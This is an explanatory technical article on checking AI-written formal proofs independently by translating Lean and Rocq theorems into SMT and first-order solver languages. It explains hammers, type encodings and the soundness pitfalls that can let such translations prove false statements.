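# Independent checking of AI-written formal proofs through translation to external solvers

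## What is a formal proof check, and where do external solvers come in?

A formal proof is a mathematical proof written in a language so precise that a computer can check every step against the axioms and the rules of logic. People write formal proofs in a proof assistant, a program that stores definitions, theorems and proofs and checks the proofs. Well-known proof assistants include Lean, Isabelle/HOL and Rocq (formerly Coq). Writing formal proofs used to be slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). In 2026 an AI system formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

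A proof assistant can also send a goal to an external solver, a separate program that searches for proofs without human guidance. Solvers are fast but work in a simpler logic, so the goal must first be translated into the solver's language. Most users do this to save work. The same translation could also help someone who has received a finished proof, perhaps from an AI system, and wants a check that does not depend on the proof assistant that accepted it. The value of that check depends on how the translation changes the theorem and whether anything verifies the solver's answer.

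### Statement, proof and kernel

In a proof assistant, the statement of a theorem and its proof are separate pieces of text. For example, Lean will accept "for all natural numbers x and y, if x + y = 0 then x = 0" as a meaningful statement whether or not it is true. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. Lean can check only whether the proof is valid.

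The Lean community kept the two questions apart in November 2026, when an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared. The hypothesis, a conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, had been open since 1859. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers put the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted the wording. Two independent tools confirmed that the new proof was for exactly that statement. Other programs checked whether the proof itself was valid.

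People rarely write formal proofs one logical rule at a time. They use tactics, which are commands such as "argue by induction" or "simplify", and each tactic runs a program that produces the low-level steps. In Lean, the tactic `omega` alone proves the small goal about x + y = 0. In Lean and Rocq, tactics build up a proof term, which the Rocq manual describes as an expression whose type corresponds to the theorem's statement. A small part of the proof assistant, the kernel, then works out the type of the finished term and compares it with the statement. If they agree, the kernel accepts the proof. A buggy tactic therefore does little harm, because the kernel rejects the bad terms it produces. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes tactics as potentially untrusted programs.

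The trusted base is everything whose failure could let a false theorem through. For an ordinary Lean proof, it includes the logic, the kernel, the compiler and machine used to run the kernel, and any axioms the author has added. Lean also lets an author leave a gap in a proof with the keyword `sorry`, and it treats the gap as an axiom. A reader should therefore use Lean to list the axioms a theorem depends on and check that the list contains nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A badly chosen statement is a separate problem, because the kernel then accepts a theorem that is true but isn't the one intended.

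Designers keep kernels small because a short program is easier to get right. Even a small kernel can be wrong, and in August 2026 Lean's developers published two reports on faults in theirs. Lean has since added four more kernels (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026).

### De Bruijn's criterion

The principle behind this design is called the de Bruijn criterion, after N. G. de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who created the early proof-checking system Automath. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, takes the definition from Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk, under which a proof assistant meets the criterion if it allows "independent checking by a small program". A proof can therefore come from a person, a tactic, a solver or a language model, and a reader who distrusts all of them can write a checker and run it. That reader has to trust only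 the checker and the logic.

People also use the name in a weaker sense. The Rocq manual uses it to mean keeping the trusted code small and well separated from the rest, but a small kernel does not by itself give an outsider anything to check. Paulson contrasts the stronger sense with the LCF architecture, which Robin Milner devised in the 1970s when proofs were filling up his machine's memory. An LCF system performs each inference and then discards it, keeping only the theorem. The programming language guarantees that only the inference rules can create an object of type "theorem". Isabelle descends from this design. It is safe if the kernel is right, but a sceptic has to trust that kernel because the system does not produce a record of the proof that another program could check.

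Someone who receives a Lean proof can export the proof term and check it with a kernel that somebody else wrote in another programming language. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) recommends using several such kernels. In the basic LCF-style design, the recipient has only a script to rerun on the same system, so any other check has to start from the formulas themselves.

### Proof by refutation

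External solvers come in two main families. SMT solvers such as Z3 and cvc5 combine a search over true/false assignments with built-in procedures for integers, arrays, bit-vectors and similar data types. First-order provers such as Vampire and E have fewer built-in procedures and repeatedly derive consequences from the axioms they are given.

Both usually work by refutation. Suppose a goal G should follow from hypotheses H₁, …, Hₙ. The tool asserts all the hypotheses together with the negation of G:

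H₁, …, Hₙ, ¬G

The solver then checks whether any interpretation makes all of these formulas true. If none does, the set is unsatisfiable, so G must hold in every interpretation where the hypotheses hold, which proves the goal.

The solver may instead report that the set is satisfiable, usually with an interpretation that looks like a counterexample, or it may give up. Giving up is unavoidable in general, because in first-order logic a fair search will eventually find a contradiction if there is one but may never stop if there is none. Only the answer "unsatisfiable" proves the goal, and any other result leaves it open.

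The goal about x + y = 0 is small enough to follow all the way round.

The tool first translates the theorem for the solver. SMT solvers have integers but no separate type of natural numbers, so the tool declares x and y as integers and adds the conditions x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0, called type guards. *crush* (He, Zhang and Gupta, 2026) presents a Lean tool that treats natural numbers this way. The solver receives four assertions: x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0, x + y = 0 and the negated goal, x ≠ 0. Without the guards, the solver could return "satisfiable" with x = 1 and y = −1, making a true theorem look false.

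With the guards in place, the solver's derivation goes roughly as follows. Since x is a nonzero integer and x ≥ 0, we have x ≥ 1. Adding y ≥ 0 gives x + y ≥ 1, which contradicts x + y = 0. The solver reports "unsatisfiable" and, on request, outputs a certificate that records the inference steps.

The next step is reconstruction, which builds a Lean proof from that record. *Lean-SMT* (Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) describes a tactic that goes through a cvc5 certificate step by step and finds a Lean justification for each step. For example, when the solver adds two inequalities, the tactic applies a lemma, already proved in Lean, that if a < b and c < d then a + c < b + d, or a variant for ≤ or =. A further piece of proof connects the simplified problem to the user's original goal.

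Lean's kernel then checks the assembled proof against the original statement about natural numbers. This final check does not use the solver, its input file or its certificate. A mistake in any of them can leave the user without a proof, but it cannot make a correct kernel accept a false theorem.

### Two things called translation

People who work with formal proofs also use "translation" to mean formalisation, the step from ordinary mathematical prose to Lean or another formal language, usually called autoformalisation when an AI system does it. This step can introduce its own errors. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an attempt at stating Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and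 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

A mathematician who knows Lean would spot that slip at once. Other statements are harder to inspect. One proposed formal version of the Hodge conjecture rests on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it is meant to formalize. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the prose proof it accompanied. If this is right, the Lean proof does not support the prose proof, though the theorem stated in Lean is still proved.

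Solver translation starts later, from a statement that is already formal, and it introduces different errors. For example, it can turn a false claim into a true one, because Lean allows a type to have no elements, while SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers, assumes that every type has at least one. One such claim is that, for any type A and any property P, if everything in A has P, then something in A has P. This is false in Lean because when A is empty, the hypothesis is trivially true but nothing in A has P. Under the SMT-LIB assumption, the hypothesis and the negated goal contradict each other, so the solver correctly answers "unsatisfiable", which means that the translated claim is true.

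The proof assistant's language and the solver's language both have exact meanings, so one can say precisely what makes a translation between them faithful, and sometimes prove that a translation is faithful. He and his colleagues proved this in Lean for the part of their translation that encodes functions. English has no exact meaning in this sense, so a person has to judge whether a formalised statement matches the English original. A faithful solver translation doesn't correct mistakes in the formalised statement. It would turn the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem into the same faulty theorem in the solver's notation.

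### Three places for a solver translation

The damage an error like the one about empty types can do depends on where in the work the translation sits.

An external solver is most often a search aid. Isabelle's Sledgehammer and Lean-SMT both use the solver to find a proof, which the kernel then checks in full. Mohamed and colleagues leave the problem of empty types to reconstruction, which fails if a step needs a type to have an element and Lean cannot establish that it has one. The only harm is some wasted time for the user, because neither the translation nor the solver belongs to the trusted base.

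A tool can also accept the solver's answer without a kernel check, but then both the solver and the translation must be trusted. The crush tool offers both modes. It was tested on 754 verification conditions, which are formulas whose truth implies that a piece of a program meets its specification. It settled 709 of them and obtained kernel-checked proofs for 693. The other 16 results depend on the solver's answer and the translation being correct. Users can also supply their own encodings, for example to send a lookup-table type to the solver as arrays. The tool checks that the types fit together, but users must make sure that the encoding has the right meaning. A careless encoding can cause the tool to accept a false theorem unless the kernel also checks the proof.

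The remaining use of external solvers is as a second check, when someone receives a proof that a kernel has already accepted and wants evidence from another source. This is now common because AI-written proofs are too many and too long for people to read. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean, and Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, calls it almost unreadable by humans. About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code. The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately misleading ones.

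This kind of checking predates the current wave of AI. *Theorem Proving in Large Formal Mathematics as an Emerging AI Field* (2012) describes a system that translated proofs from Mizar, a proof assistant with a large library, into a format for first-order provers and passed them to a verifier called GDV. According to *TPTP World Infrastructure for Non-classical Logics* (2025), GDV checks the structure of a derivation, for instance that it is not circular, and then uses a trusted prover to re-prove that each formula follows from the ones it was derived from. On 252 selected Mizar problems, the provers confirmed 99.8% of the steps. Taprogge, Sariyanto and Steen (2026) built a newer checker, Nörgler, on the same approach.

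The 99.8% figure is impressive, but both successes and failures are hard to interpret. When a prover fails on a step, the step may be wrong, the translation may have dropped something the prover needed, or the prover may have run out of time. When it succeeds, it has proved the translated formula, and the recipient still needs reason to think that this formula means the same as the original. When a solver is used as a search aid, the kernel provides that assurance. The recipient could also use the kernel, by reconstructing the solver's proof inside the proof assistant, but the second check was supposed to avoid relying on that kernel.

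## How is a theorem translated into a solver's language?

A translator has to rewrite whatever the solver's simpler logic cannot express, and each rewriting could change the meaning.

### The gap between the logics

*Lean-auto* (Qian, Clune and colleagues, 2025) presents a translator that other Lean tools build on and ranks the logics involved by how much each can express.

Untyped first-order logic is the weakest of the logics involved. It has a single pool of objects, so "for all x" covers numbers, lists and everything else. Many-sorted first-order logic, which SMT solvers use, divides the objects into sorts, so a variable can range over the integers alone. In higher-order logic, variables can also range over functions, and a function can take another function as its argument. Isabelle/HOL adds polymorphism, which lets one statement cover all types. For example, "reversing a list twice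 gives back the same list" can be stated once for lists with any type of element.

Lean and Rocq use dependent type theory, in which a type can also depend on a value. Lean's type `Fin n` contains the natural numbers below n, with an addition that wraps around at n. This Lean statement says that the addition is commutative for every n:

```
∀ (n : Nat) (u v : Fin n), u + v = v + u
```

None of the weaker logics can express this directly. A many-sorted problem has to list its sorts before any variable takes a value, but here the type of u and v changes with n. Blanchette, Kaliszyk and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Hammering towards QED* that proof assistants based on type theory are not easy to connect to first-order provers. At that time, Isabelle and Mizar had hammers but Rocq and Lean did not. A hammer selects premises, translates a goal, calls external solvers and tries to reconstruct the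 proof.

### Choosing premises and unfolding definitions

A hammer starts by choosing premises, because a library such as Mathlib has far more theorems than a solver can search through. In *Hammer for Coq*, Czajka and Kaliszyk (2018) describe how their Rocq hammer, CoqHammer, chooses them. It compares the constants in the goal with those in earlier theorems and gives rare constants more weight. It then favours the theorems that people used to prove similar statements.

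Someone with a finished proof can read the premises off the proof term instead of guessing them. That list may be too short, because a proof assistant does some reasoning by computation while it checks types, so a proof can depend on a function's definition without citing it. Czajka and Kaliszyk (2016), in *Goal Translation for a Hammer for Coq (Extended Abstract)*, took every constant in a theorem's existing proof, then added the constants in their types and definitions, two levels deep. The resulting problems averaged 193 first-order axioms.

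Next the tool negates the goal and unfolds definitions. He and colleagues illustrate this with a function `double`, where double(x) means x + x. The hypothesis is 0 ≤ x and the goal is 0 ≤ double(x). A solver that received only the name `double` could treat it as any function at all, and could answer "satisfiable" with double(1) = −5. Their tool crush therefore replaces double(x) by its definition and sends two formulas that contradict each other:

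```
0 ≤ x
¬ (0 ≤ x + x)
```

crush also keeps a proof, which Lean's kernel can check, that the rewritten formula equals the original one.

Unfolding every definition makes the formulas enormous, so a translator has to choose which ones to unfold. Qian and colleagues measured the growth on 512 randomly chosen Mathlib theorems and their premises. Lean's most cautious setting made the problems about 6 times as large on average. Under the default setting, which unfolds most definitions, 83 problems ran out of time or memory and the rest grew by an average factor of more than 300,000. Lean-auto therefore uses the cautious setting and leaves further unfolding to the user. Lean-auto's page on Reservoir, the Lean package registry, lists one option for unfolding a named definition and another for adding its defining equations as premises.

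Type classes also have to go. These are the mechanism by which Lean lets one symbol, such as +, stand for different operations on different types. The expression `x + y` is short for something like this:

```
HAdd.hAdd α β γ inst x y
```

Here α, β and γ are types, and `inst` is a record that holds the addition operation. Lean finds the record automatically and often builds it from many smaller ones, so it can be very long. Lean-auto treats everything before x as a single symbol, say h, and sends h(x, y). If a class includes axioms, as the class of groups does, the translator adds them as explicit assumptions.

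### Types as predicates, or a copy for each type

After these steps, the problem may still contain polymorphic and dependent types. CoqHammer describes the types inside the formulas, while Lean-auto and Isabelle's Sledgehammer make a separate copy of each statement for each relevant type.

CoqHammer translates into untyped first-order logic and adds a predicate T, where T(t, τ) means "t has type τ". Each quantifier gets a type guard, so "for every natural number x" becomes "for every x, if T(x, nat), then". A function f has type α → β if it sends everything of type α to something of type β:

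∀x. T(x, α) → T(f x, β)

First-order logic cannot apply a variable such as f to an argument, so "f x" is shorthand for a term built with a special application symbol. CoqHammer also has a predicate P, where P(t) means that the proposition t is provable.

Czajka and Kaliszyk give an example with a type N and a proposition α. The function f takes a proof of α and an element of N and returns an element of N. The statement says that f q x = x for every x in N, every such f and every proof q of α. CoqHammer turns it into this formula:

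∀x. T(x, N) → ∀f. (P(α) → ∀y. T(y, N) → T(f y, N)) → P(α) → f x = x

The type of f has become the condition in brackets. The translation drops the proof q, so "f q x" becomes "f x". CoqHammer treats all proofs of a proposition as interchangeable, so it keeps only the condition that α is provable.

Each data type has its own axioms. For lists, the axioms are that an empty list never equals a non-empty one, that two non-empty lists are equal only if their first elements are equal and their remainders are equal, and that every list is either empty or non-empty. Dependent types cause no special difficulty, because T(u, Fin n) is an ordinary formula about u and n.

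Making copies of statements for particular types is called monomorphization. Qian and colleagues explain it with a goal about lists, where A and B are arbitrary types, f is a function from A to B, and xs is a list of elements of A:

reverse (map f (reverse xs)) = map f xs

There are two premises, and both hold for lists of any type:

map f (reverse l) = reverse (map f l)

reverse (reverse l) = l

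Lean-auto finds three list functions in the goal: `reverse` on lists of A, `reverse` on lists of B, and `map` from A to B. It matches them against the premises to see which copies could be useful. Among the results are the first premise for A and B, and the second premise for A and for B. Lean-auto then gives each function a plain name, such as rA, rB and mAB, and treats "list of A" and "list of B" as two unrelated basic types. The negated goal becomes:

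rB(mAB(f, rA(xs))) ≠ mAB(f, xs)

A prover can now use the first premise to replace mAB(f, rA(xs)) with rB(mAB(f, xs)). The second premise then cancels the two applications of rB, and the result contradicts the negated goal.

A new copy may mention types that require more copies, so Lean-auto repeats the matching until nothing new appears or it reaches a preset limit. It also has to detect when two expressions that look different are equal by computation. Otherwise it would give them different names, and the solver would treat them as unrelated.

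The same method can handle many statements about `Fin n`. To prove something for every n, Lean-auto fixes an arbitrary n. `Fin n` is then a single type with a single addition function, so both can have plain names. The method fails when a formula must cover `Fin m` for all m at once and no set of copies for particular values of m is enough.

### What each strategy costs

A translation is sound if the original problem is unsatisfiable whenever the translated problem is. It is complete if every provable goal stays provable after translation.

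Monomorphization is sound because each copy of a premise follows from the premise, and the plain names only abbreviate Lean expressions. Replacing the names with those expressions turns a proof of the translated goal into a proof of the original. The problem of empty types arises later, when the tool writes the result in SMT-LIB. Monomorphization is also incomplete, because the search for copies may stop too early or the proof may need a statement that no set of copies can replace. Qian and colleagues leave some statements, such as those asserting that a type with some property exists, to future work.

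Describing types inside the formulas is closer to complete, but it makes the formulas long. Designers shorten them by leaving parts out, which can make the translation unsound. Czajka and Kaliszyk say that CoqHammer's translation is neither sound nor complete. Among other things, it omits some type guards and the rules that stop a type from containing itself. They accept this because CoqHammer uses the solver only to identify the lemmas a proof needs, then searches for a new proof inside Rocq. Unsoundness is harder to accept when the solver's answer is itself meant to count as evidence.

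The difference in size may be large, but the evidence is indirect. On the same 512 Mathlib theorems, Lean-auto's output had an average size of 112, and Qian and colleagues estimate at least 1,503 for the other strategy. They did not run a translator of that kind, but used the average size of the original Lean problems as a lower estimate, because encoding types usually makes a problem longer. The averages leave out 88 theorems on which Lean-auto failed. Averaged problem by problem, Lean-auto's output was 23% of the original size, so the biggest problems must have shrunk the most.

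### Functions passed as arguments

In the list example, mAB still takes the function f as an argument. The prover Zipperposition accepts formulas like this because it works in higher-order logic, but SMT solvers only partly support it. The crush tool removes such arguments by turning functions into ordinary objects, a technique called defunctionalization.

He and colleagues illustrate this with a small function over four-bit words. The function computes the NAND (bitwise "and" followed by "not") of a word y and a fixed mask m, then takes the NAND of the result with itself. The theorem applies a procedure called `run` to this function and a word x, assuming only that run(f, x) = f(x) for every f and x. The goal is to prove that the result equals x AND m.

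crush first declares a new sort, Fn, whose elements stand for functions from words to words. It also declares a symbol `app` that takes an element of Fn and a word and returns a word, so that f(x) becomes app(f, x). The masking function becomes a constant c of sort Fn, and an equation says what it does:

∀y. app(c, y) = nand(nand(y, m), nand(y, m))

The hypothesis about `run` and the negated goal become:

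∀f, y. run(f, y) = app(f, y)

run(c, x) ≠ and(x, m)

These are first-order formulas, because f now ranges over the objects of sort Fn. A solver can refute them by substituting c for f and x for y in the hypothesis, which gives run(c, x) = app(c, x). By the defining equation, this equals nand(nand(x, m), nand(x, m)). The NAND of a word with itself flips every bit, so the outer NAND undoes the "not" in the inner one and leaves x AND m, which contradicts the negated goal.

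The mask is fixed in this theorem. If it varied, c would take the mask as an argument, and c(m) would be a different object for each m. When a goal is an equality between two functions, crush adds an axiom that two functions are equal if they give the same output for every input. The encoding covers only functions whose result type does not depend on the input.

### Choosing the solver's types

The translator must also choose a built-in solver type to represent each Lean type. A natural number becomes an integer with the guard x ≥ 0, but other types can be represented in more than one way. Lean's `UInt16`, the type of 16-bit unsigned integers, could become a bit-vector of length 16 or an integer with the guard 0 ≤ x < 65,536.

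The choice of encoding can decide whether the solver finishes. Galois' *Automated Lean Proofs for Every Type* describes the verification of part of Jolt, a system that lets users check quickly that a program ran correctly. The theorems concerned elements of a finite field (a number system with finitely many elements), for which SMT solvers have a procedure, but these elements only took the values 0 and 1. The finite-field procedure timed out on nine of ten randomly chosen parts of the system. The Galois team then wrote a tactic that converted the problems to bit-vectors, and it settled all ten in under three minutes.

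The conversion needs its own proof that every intermediate value fits in the new type. For example, x + y − xy is never negative when x and y are 0 or 1, but bounding x + y and xy separately doesn't prove this. The minimum of x + y is 0 and the maximum of xy is 1, so the separate bounds allow −1. Ruling out −1 requires considering x and y together, because the two extremes never occur at once. The tactic uses general lemmas about ranges where they are enough and otherwise goes through the possible values.

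### From a Lean goal to an SMT-LIB file

Mohamed and colleagues trace one theorem about groups all the way from Lean to the file that the solver reads. It says that an element e of a group satisfies e * a = a for every a exactly when e is the identity element, 1:

```
∀ (G : Type u) [Group G] (e : G),
  (∀ (a : G), e * a = a) ↔ e = 1
```

Lean-SMT first calls Lean-auto, which replaces the type class `Group` with the group's operations and axioms. Lean-SMT then replaces "if and only if" with an equality between two truth values, negates the goal and writes an SMT-LIB file. The version below has the same content but uses plainer names, with `mul` for multiplication, `inv` for the inverse and `one` for the identity element.

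```
(declare-sort G 0)
(declare-fun mul (G G) G)
(declare-fun inv (G) G)
(declare-const one G)
(declare-const e G)
(assert (forall ((a G)) (= (mul one a) a)))
(assert (forall ((a G)) (= (mul (inv a) a) one)))
(assert (forall ((a G) (b G) (c G))
  (= (mul (mul a b) c) (mul a (mul b c)))))
(assert (distinct
  (forall ((a G)) (= (mul e a) a))
  (= e one)))
(check-sat)
```

SMT-LIB puts each operator before its arguments, so `(mul e a)` means e * a.

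The first line declares a sort `G`, and the `0` means that `G` takes no parameters. The second line declares `mul` as a function that takes two elements of `G` and returns an element of `G`, and the third declares `inv` as a function from `G` to `G`. The next two lines declare `one` and `e` as elements of `G`. So far the solver may interpret these names in any way.

The first three assertions give the names their meaning by requiring that 1 * a = a, that the inverse of a times a equals 1, and that multiplication is associative. The fourth assertion is the negated goal, which requires that exactly one of "e leaves every element unchanged" and "e equals 1" is true. The command `check-sat` then starts the search for an interpretation that satisfies all four.

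No such interpretation exists. If e leaves every element unchanged, then e * e = e, and multiplying both sides on the left by the inverse of e gives e = 1. Conversely, if e = 1, then e leaves every element unchanged by the first assertion. The two truth values therefore always agree, and the solver should return "unsatisfiable".

A person can compare this file with the Lean theorem in a few minutes and see that every assertion belongs there. If Lean-auto had left out an axiom, the solver might not have found a contradiction, but any it did find would still be valid. An extra or wrong axiom would be worse, since it could make the file unsatisfiable when the theorem is false. Nobody will check each axiom by eye when there are hundreds.

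First-order provers such as Vampire read TPTP, which expresses the same content in a different notation. The first group axiom could look like this:

```
fof(one_mul, axiom, ![A] : (mul(one, A) = A)).
```

Each TPTP formula has a name and a role. The translator can label the goal `conjecture`, and the prover then does the negating.

### Lean-auto's test on Mathlib

Qian and colleagues tested Lean-auto on about 149,000 theorems from Mathlib, leaving out nearly 28,000 others for technical reasons. For each theorem, they supplied the theorems used in its human-written proof as premises and allowed 10 seconds. They also prevented tools from proving a theorem by citing the theorem itself, which can happen in Lean when a tactic automatically uses everything in the library with a certain tag.

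Lean-auto was paired with four provers. One of them, Duper, is written in Lean, and Lean's kernel checks the proofs it finds. Aesop, a Lean tactic that searches for proofs without any translation, was run for comparison and had the best results among the existing tools.

| Tool | Theorems solved | Share | Average time when solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean-auto with Duper | 54,570 | 36.6% | 1.09 s |
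| Lean-auto with Z3 | 54,210 | 36.3% | 0.86 s |
| Lean-auto with cvc5 | 54,316 | 36.4% | 0.81 s |
| Lean-auto with Zipperposition | 54,817 | 36.8% | 0.77 s |
| Aesop | 47,060 | 31.6% | 0.09 s |

Together, the four provers solved 61,906 theorems, or 41.5%. They work in quite different ways, yet their individual totals lie within about 600 theorems of each other. This suggests that the translation, the premises and the time limit restrict the results at least as much as the choice of prover. Duper's results also suggest that the translation matters. Duper can read Lean problems directly, but on the sample of 512 theorems it solved only 42 that way, against 189 with Lean-auto.

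CoqHammer's translation had a similar success rate in 2016. At least one of Vampire, Z3 and E solved 35.3% of 20,803 problems from Rocq's standard library, with 30 seconds each. The library, the time limit and the way of collecting premises all differed, so the two figures don't show which strategy is better.

The Lean-auto test took its premises from the human proofs, so it does not measure how well a tool chooses premises. This makes the result more useful for rechecking a finished proof, where the premises are also known. In the test, the solver had to prove each theorem in one go, but someone rechecking a proof could send it one step at a time. The provers that confirmed 99.8% of the steps in the Mizar experiment had a much easier task than those in the Lean-auto test.

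The results for Z3, cvc5 and Zipperposition also depend on trusting the solver and the translation, because Lean-auto does not turn those solvers' answers into proofs that the kernel can check. The theorems all came from Mathlib and already had proofs that Lean accepted. With Duper, 63% of them still went unsolved, so a failure is very weak evidence that a proof is wrong. The test contained no false statements, so it could not measure how often a translation would let a solver prove one.

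## How can a translation change what a theorem says?

A false theorem has a counterexample, an interpretation in which its hypotheses are true and its goal is false. If the original problem has a counterexample, a sound translation of it has one too, so a correct solver cannot answer "unsatisfiable".

*Encoding Monomorphic and Polymorphic Types* (Blanchette, Böhme and colleagues, 2016) defines a translation as sound if every satisfiable problem remains satisfiable after translation. This is equivalent to the definition in the previous section but easier to apply, because one can take a false theorem, find its counterexample and check whether the translation has lost it. Completeness is the reverse condition, that the translation never creates a counterexample the original did not have.

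### Which changes are dangerous

The statement "for every integer x, if x ≥ 0, then x > 0" is false, and its only counterexample is x = 0. If a translator strengthens the hypothesis to x ≥ 1, that counterexample disappears, and the solver proves the translated statement even though the original is false. The same happens if the translator weakens the goal to x ≥ 0.

Weakening a hypothesis or strengthening the goal can stop the solver from proving a true theorem, but it won't lead the user to believe a false one. For example, x ≥ 2 implies x > 0. If the translation changes the hypothesis to x ≥ 0, the solver finds the spurious counterexample x = 0. If it instead changes the goal to x > 5, the solver finds x = 3.

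The tool negates the goal before sending it, and weakening a goal strengthens its negation. Each formula in the solver's file, whether a hypothesis or the negated goal, may therefore be weaker than the original but never stronger.

### Types with no elements

The claim about empty types from the opening section (if everything in A has property P, then something in A has P) fails this test because its counterexample is an empty type, and SMT-LIB requires every sort to be non-empty.

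The problem can arise in a theorem that never mentions empty types. Consider the false claim that for every natural number n, the type `Fin n` of natural numbers below n has an element. The counterexample is n = 0. A translator that uses monomorphization fixes an arbitrary n and turns `Fin n` into a plain sort S. The negated goal can then be written like this:

∀x : S. x ≠ x

Only an empty sort could satisfy this formula, so the solver answers "unsatisfiable". The counterexample vanished when `Fin n` became a sort.

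In many theorems, the assumption that every type is nonempty is harmless. Mohamed and colleagues point out that their translation of the group theorem is sound because every group contains an identity element. For other theorems, Lean-SMT relies on reconstruction to detect any resulting error. Describing types by predicates avoids the assumption. In CoqHammer's encoding, T(x, A) can be false for every x, which allows the type A to be empty.

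Whether a translation can safely assume that a type has an element also depends on the proof assistant. Every type in Isabelle/HOL has at least one. When Blanchette and colleagues replace a type by a guard, they therefore ensure that at least one object satisfies the guard, adding an axiom if necessary. Without this axiom, some theorems could no longer be proved after translation. A translator for Lean that copied the axiom would be unsound, because types in Lean can be empty.

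### Subtraction that stops at zero

Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction gives 0 whenever the ordinary difference would be negative. Thus 2 − 3 is 0, and 2 − 3 + 3 is 3. The statement 2 − 3 + 3 = 2 is therefore false for Lean's natural numbers, although it is true for integers. If a translator replaces Lean's subtraction with the solver's integer subtraction, the solver can prove this false statement.

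The general version is easier to overlook: for all natural numbers x and y, x − y + y = x. In Lean this fails whenever y is greater than x. Type guards do not help, because the solver then receives these three assertions:

x ≥ 0

y ≥ 0

x − y + y ≠ x

No integers satisfy the last one. The variables have kept their range, but the operation between them has changed. A correct translator sends Lean's subtraction as a conditional, which SMT-LIB writes with `ite`, short for "if-then-else":

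```
(ite (<= y x) (- x y) 0)
```

With this definition, x = 2 and y = 3 again make the left side 3, and the solver can find the counterexample.

The wrong translation also makes the solver reject some theorems that Lean can prove. For example, Lean can prove 2 − 3 = 0 for natural numbers, but the solver would compute 2 − 3 as −1.

Other changes of number type carry the same risk. Arithmetic on bit-vectors of length 4 wraps around at 16, so 15 + 1 = 0. The false claim that some natural number x satisfies x + 1 = 0 would become true if a translator encoded x as such a bit-vector. Galois' tactic rules this out by proving that every intermediate value fits in the bit-vector.

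### A missing guard

Lean's library contains the theorem that every natural number is at least 0. A tool that selects premises could easily include it. If the tool sends natural numbers as integers with the proper guard, the theorem becomes a triviality:

∀n. n ≥ 0 → n ≥ 0

If the translator forgets the guard, it becomes a false claim about integers:

∀n. n ≥ 0

Substituting −1 for n gives −1 ≥ 0. The solver can derive a contradiction without using the goal, so it will "prove" any goal in that file, including 0 = 1.

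Some missing guards do less damage than this. In the earlier theorem about x + y = 0, the guards gave the solver information about two unknown numbers, so leaving them out weakened the assumptions and only prevented a proof. A guard inside a "for all" assertion restricts the assertion to the objects it is meant for, so removing it makes the assertion stronger.

The goal can cause the trouble too. Take again the false claim that some natural number n satisfies n + 1 = 0. Its negation is a "for all" statement:

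∀n. n ≥ 0 → n + 1 ≠ 0

Without the guard, the formula also covers −1, where it is false. The solver returns "unsatisfiable" and so proves the false claim, even though every premise in the file may be correct.

The Lean tool crush inserts these guards, but the soundness proof by He and colleagues does not cover them. Their proof gives each basic type a separate collection of values, which rules out placing the natural numbers inside the integers.

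### A one-element type

Lean's type `Unit` has exactly one element, written `()`. It is therefore a theorem that every x of type `Unit` equals `()`. A translator to untyped first-order logic could simply delete the types, which would give:

∀x. x = unit

The variable x now ranges over every object in the problem, so all of them are equal. If another premise implies 0 ≠ 1, the premises contradict each other. Blanchette and colleagues note that a contradiction also follows from any two terms that must differ, or from any property that holds for one object and fails for another.

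Other finite types cause the same problem. Every Boolean value is either true or false. Without types, this means there are at most two objects, which contradicts the existence of three different numbers.

Deleting types also merges different uses of one symbol. For natural numbers, n ≠ 0 implies n > 0. Without types, the solver can apply this rule to the integer −1 and conclude that −1 > 0.

### Division by zero

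Some mismatches between the two languages are safe. For integers, Lean defines x / 0 as 0. SMT-LIB also gives x / 0 a value, but the standard does not fix which one, so x / 0 may be 0 in one interpretation and 7 in another.

Lean can prove 5 / 0 = 0, but SMT-LIB allows division by zero to have any value. A solver can therefore set 5 / 0 to 7, answer "satisfiable" and leave the goal unproved. This difference cannot make a false statement provable, because SMT-LIB also allows Lean's value of 0. Any counterexample in Lean that relies on x / 0 = 0 is still available to the solver. The translator can make the goal provable again by adding the premise that x / 0 = 0 for every x, which is true in Lean.

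In SMT-LIB, unsigned bit-vector division by zero returns a bit-vector of all ones, which is 15 for length 4. Lean's ordinary bit-vector division returns 0. A translator that matched the two operations by name would let the solver prove that 5 / 0 = 15. Lean also has a division operation that follows SMT-LIB's convention, which a translator can map directly. For the ordinary operation, the translator has to treat division by zero as a separate case.

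### How Sledgehammer's types became sound

Isabelle's Sledgehammer used an unsound translation early on. The translation gave polymorphic symbols their types as extra arguments. For example, the empty list became nil(A), so the solver could distinguish an empty list of numbers from an empty list of Booleans. But variables still had no types, so the axiom for a one-element type made all objects equal.

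Jia Meng and Lawrence Paulson added a filter to Sledgehammer that removed any premise of the form "every x is one of a₁, …, aₙ". The filter prevented some valid proofs, because some theorems need such premises. It still let false proofs through, because other formulas can also limit the size of a type.

Sound encodings already existed. One attaches a tag to each term, so that x becomes t(A, x), where A is its type. Another uses guards, as CoqHammer does. Both made the problems much larger. On test problems with about 50 premises each, Blanchette and colleagues counted an average of 1,870 symbols using the type-argument encoding, 4,339 using tags and 4,051 using guards. Larger problems slow provers down, so developers had to choose between soundness and speed.

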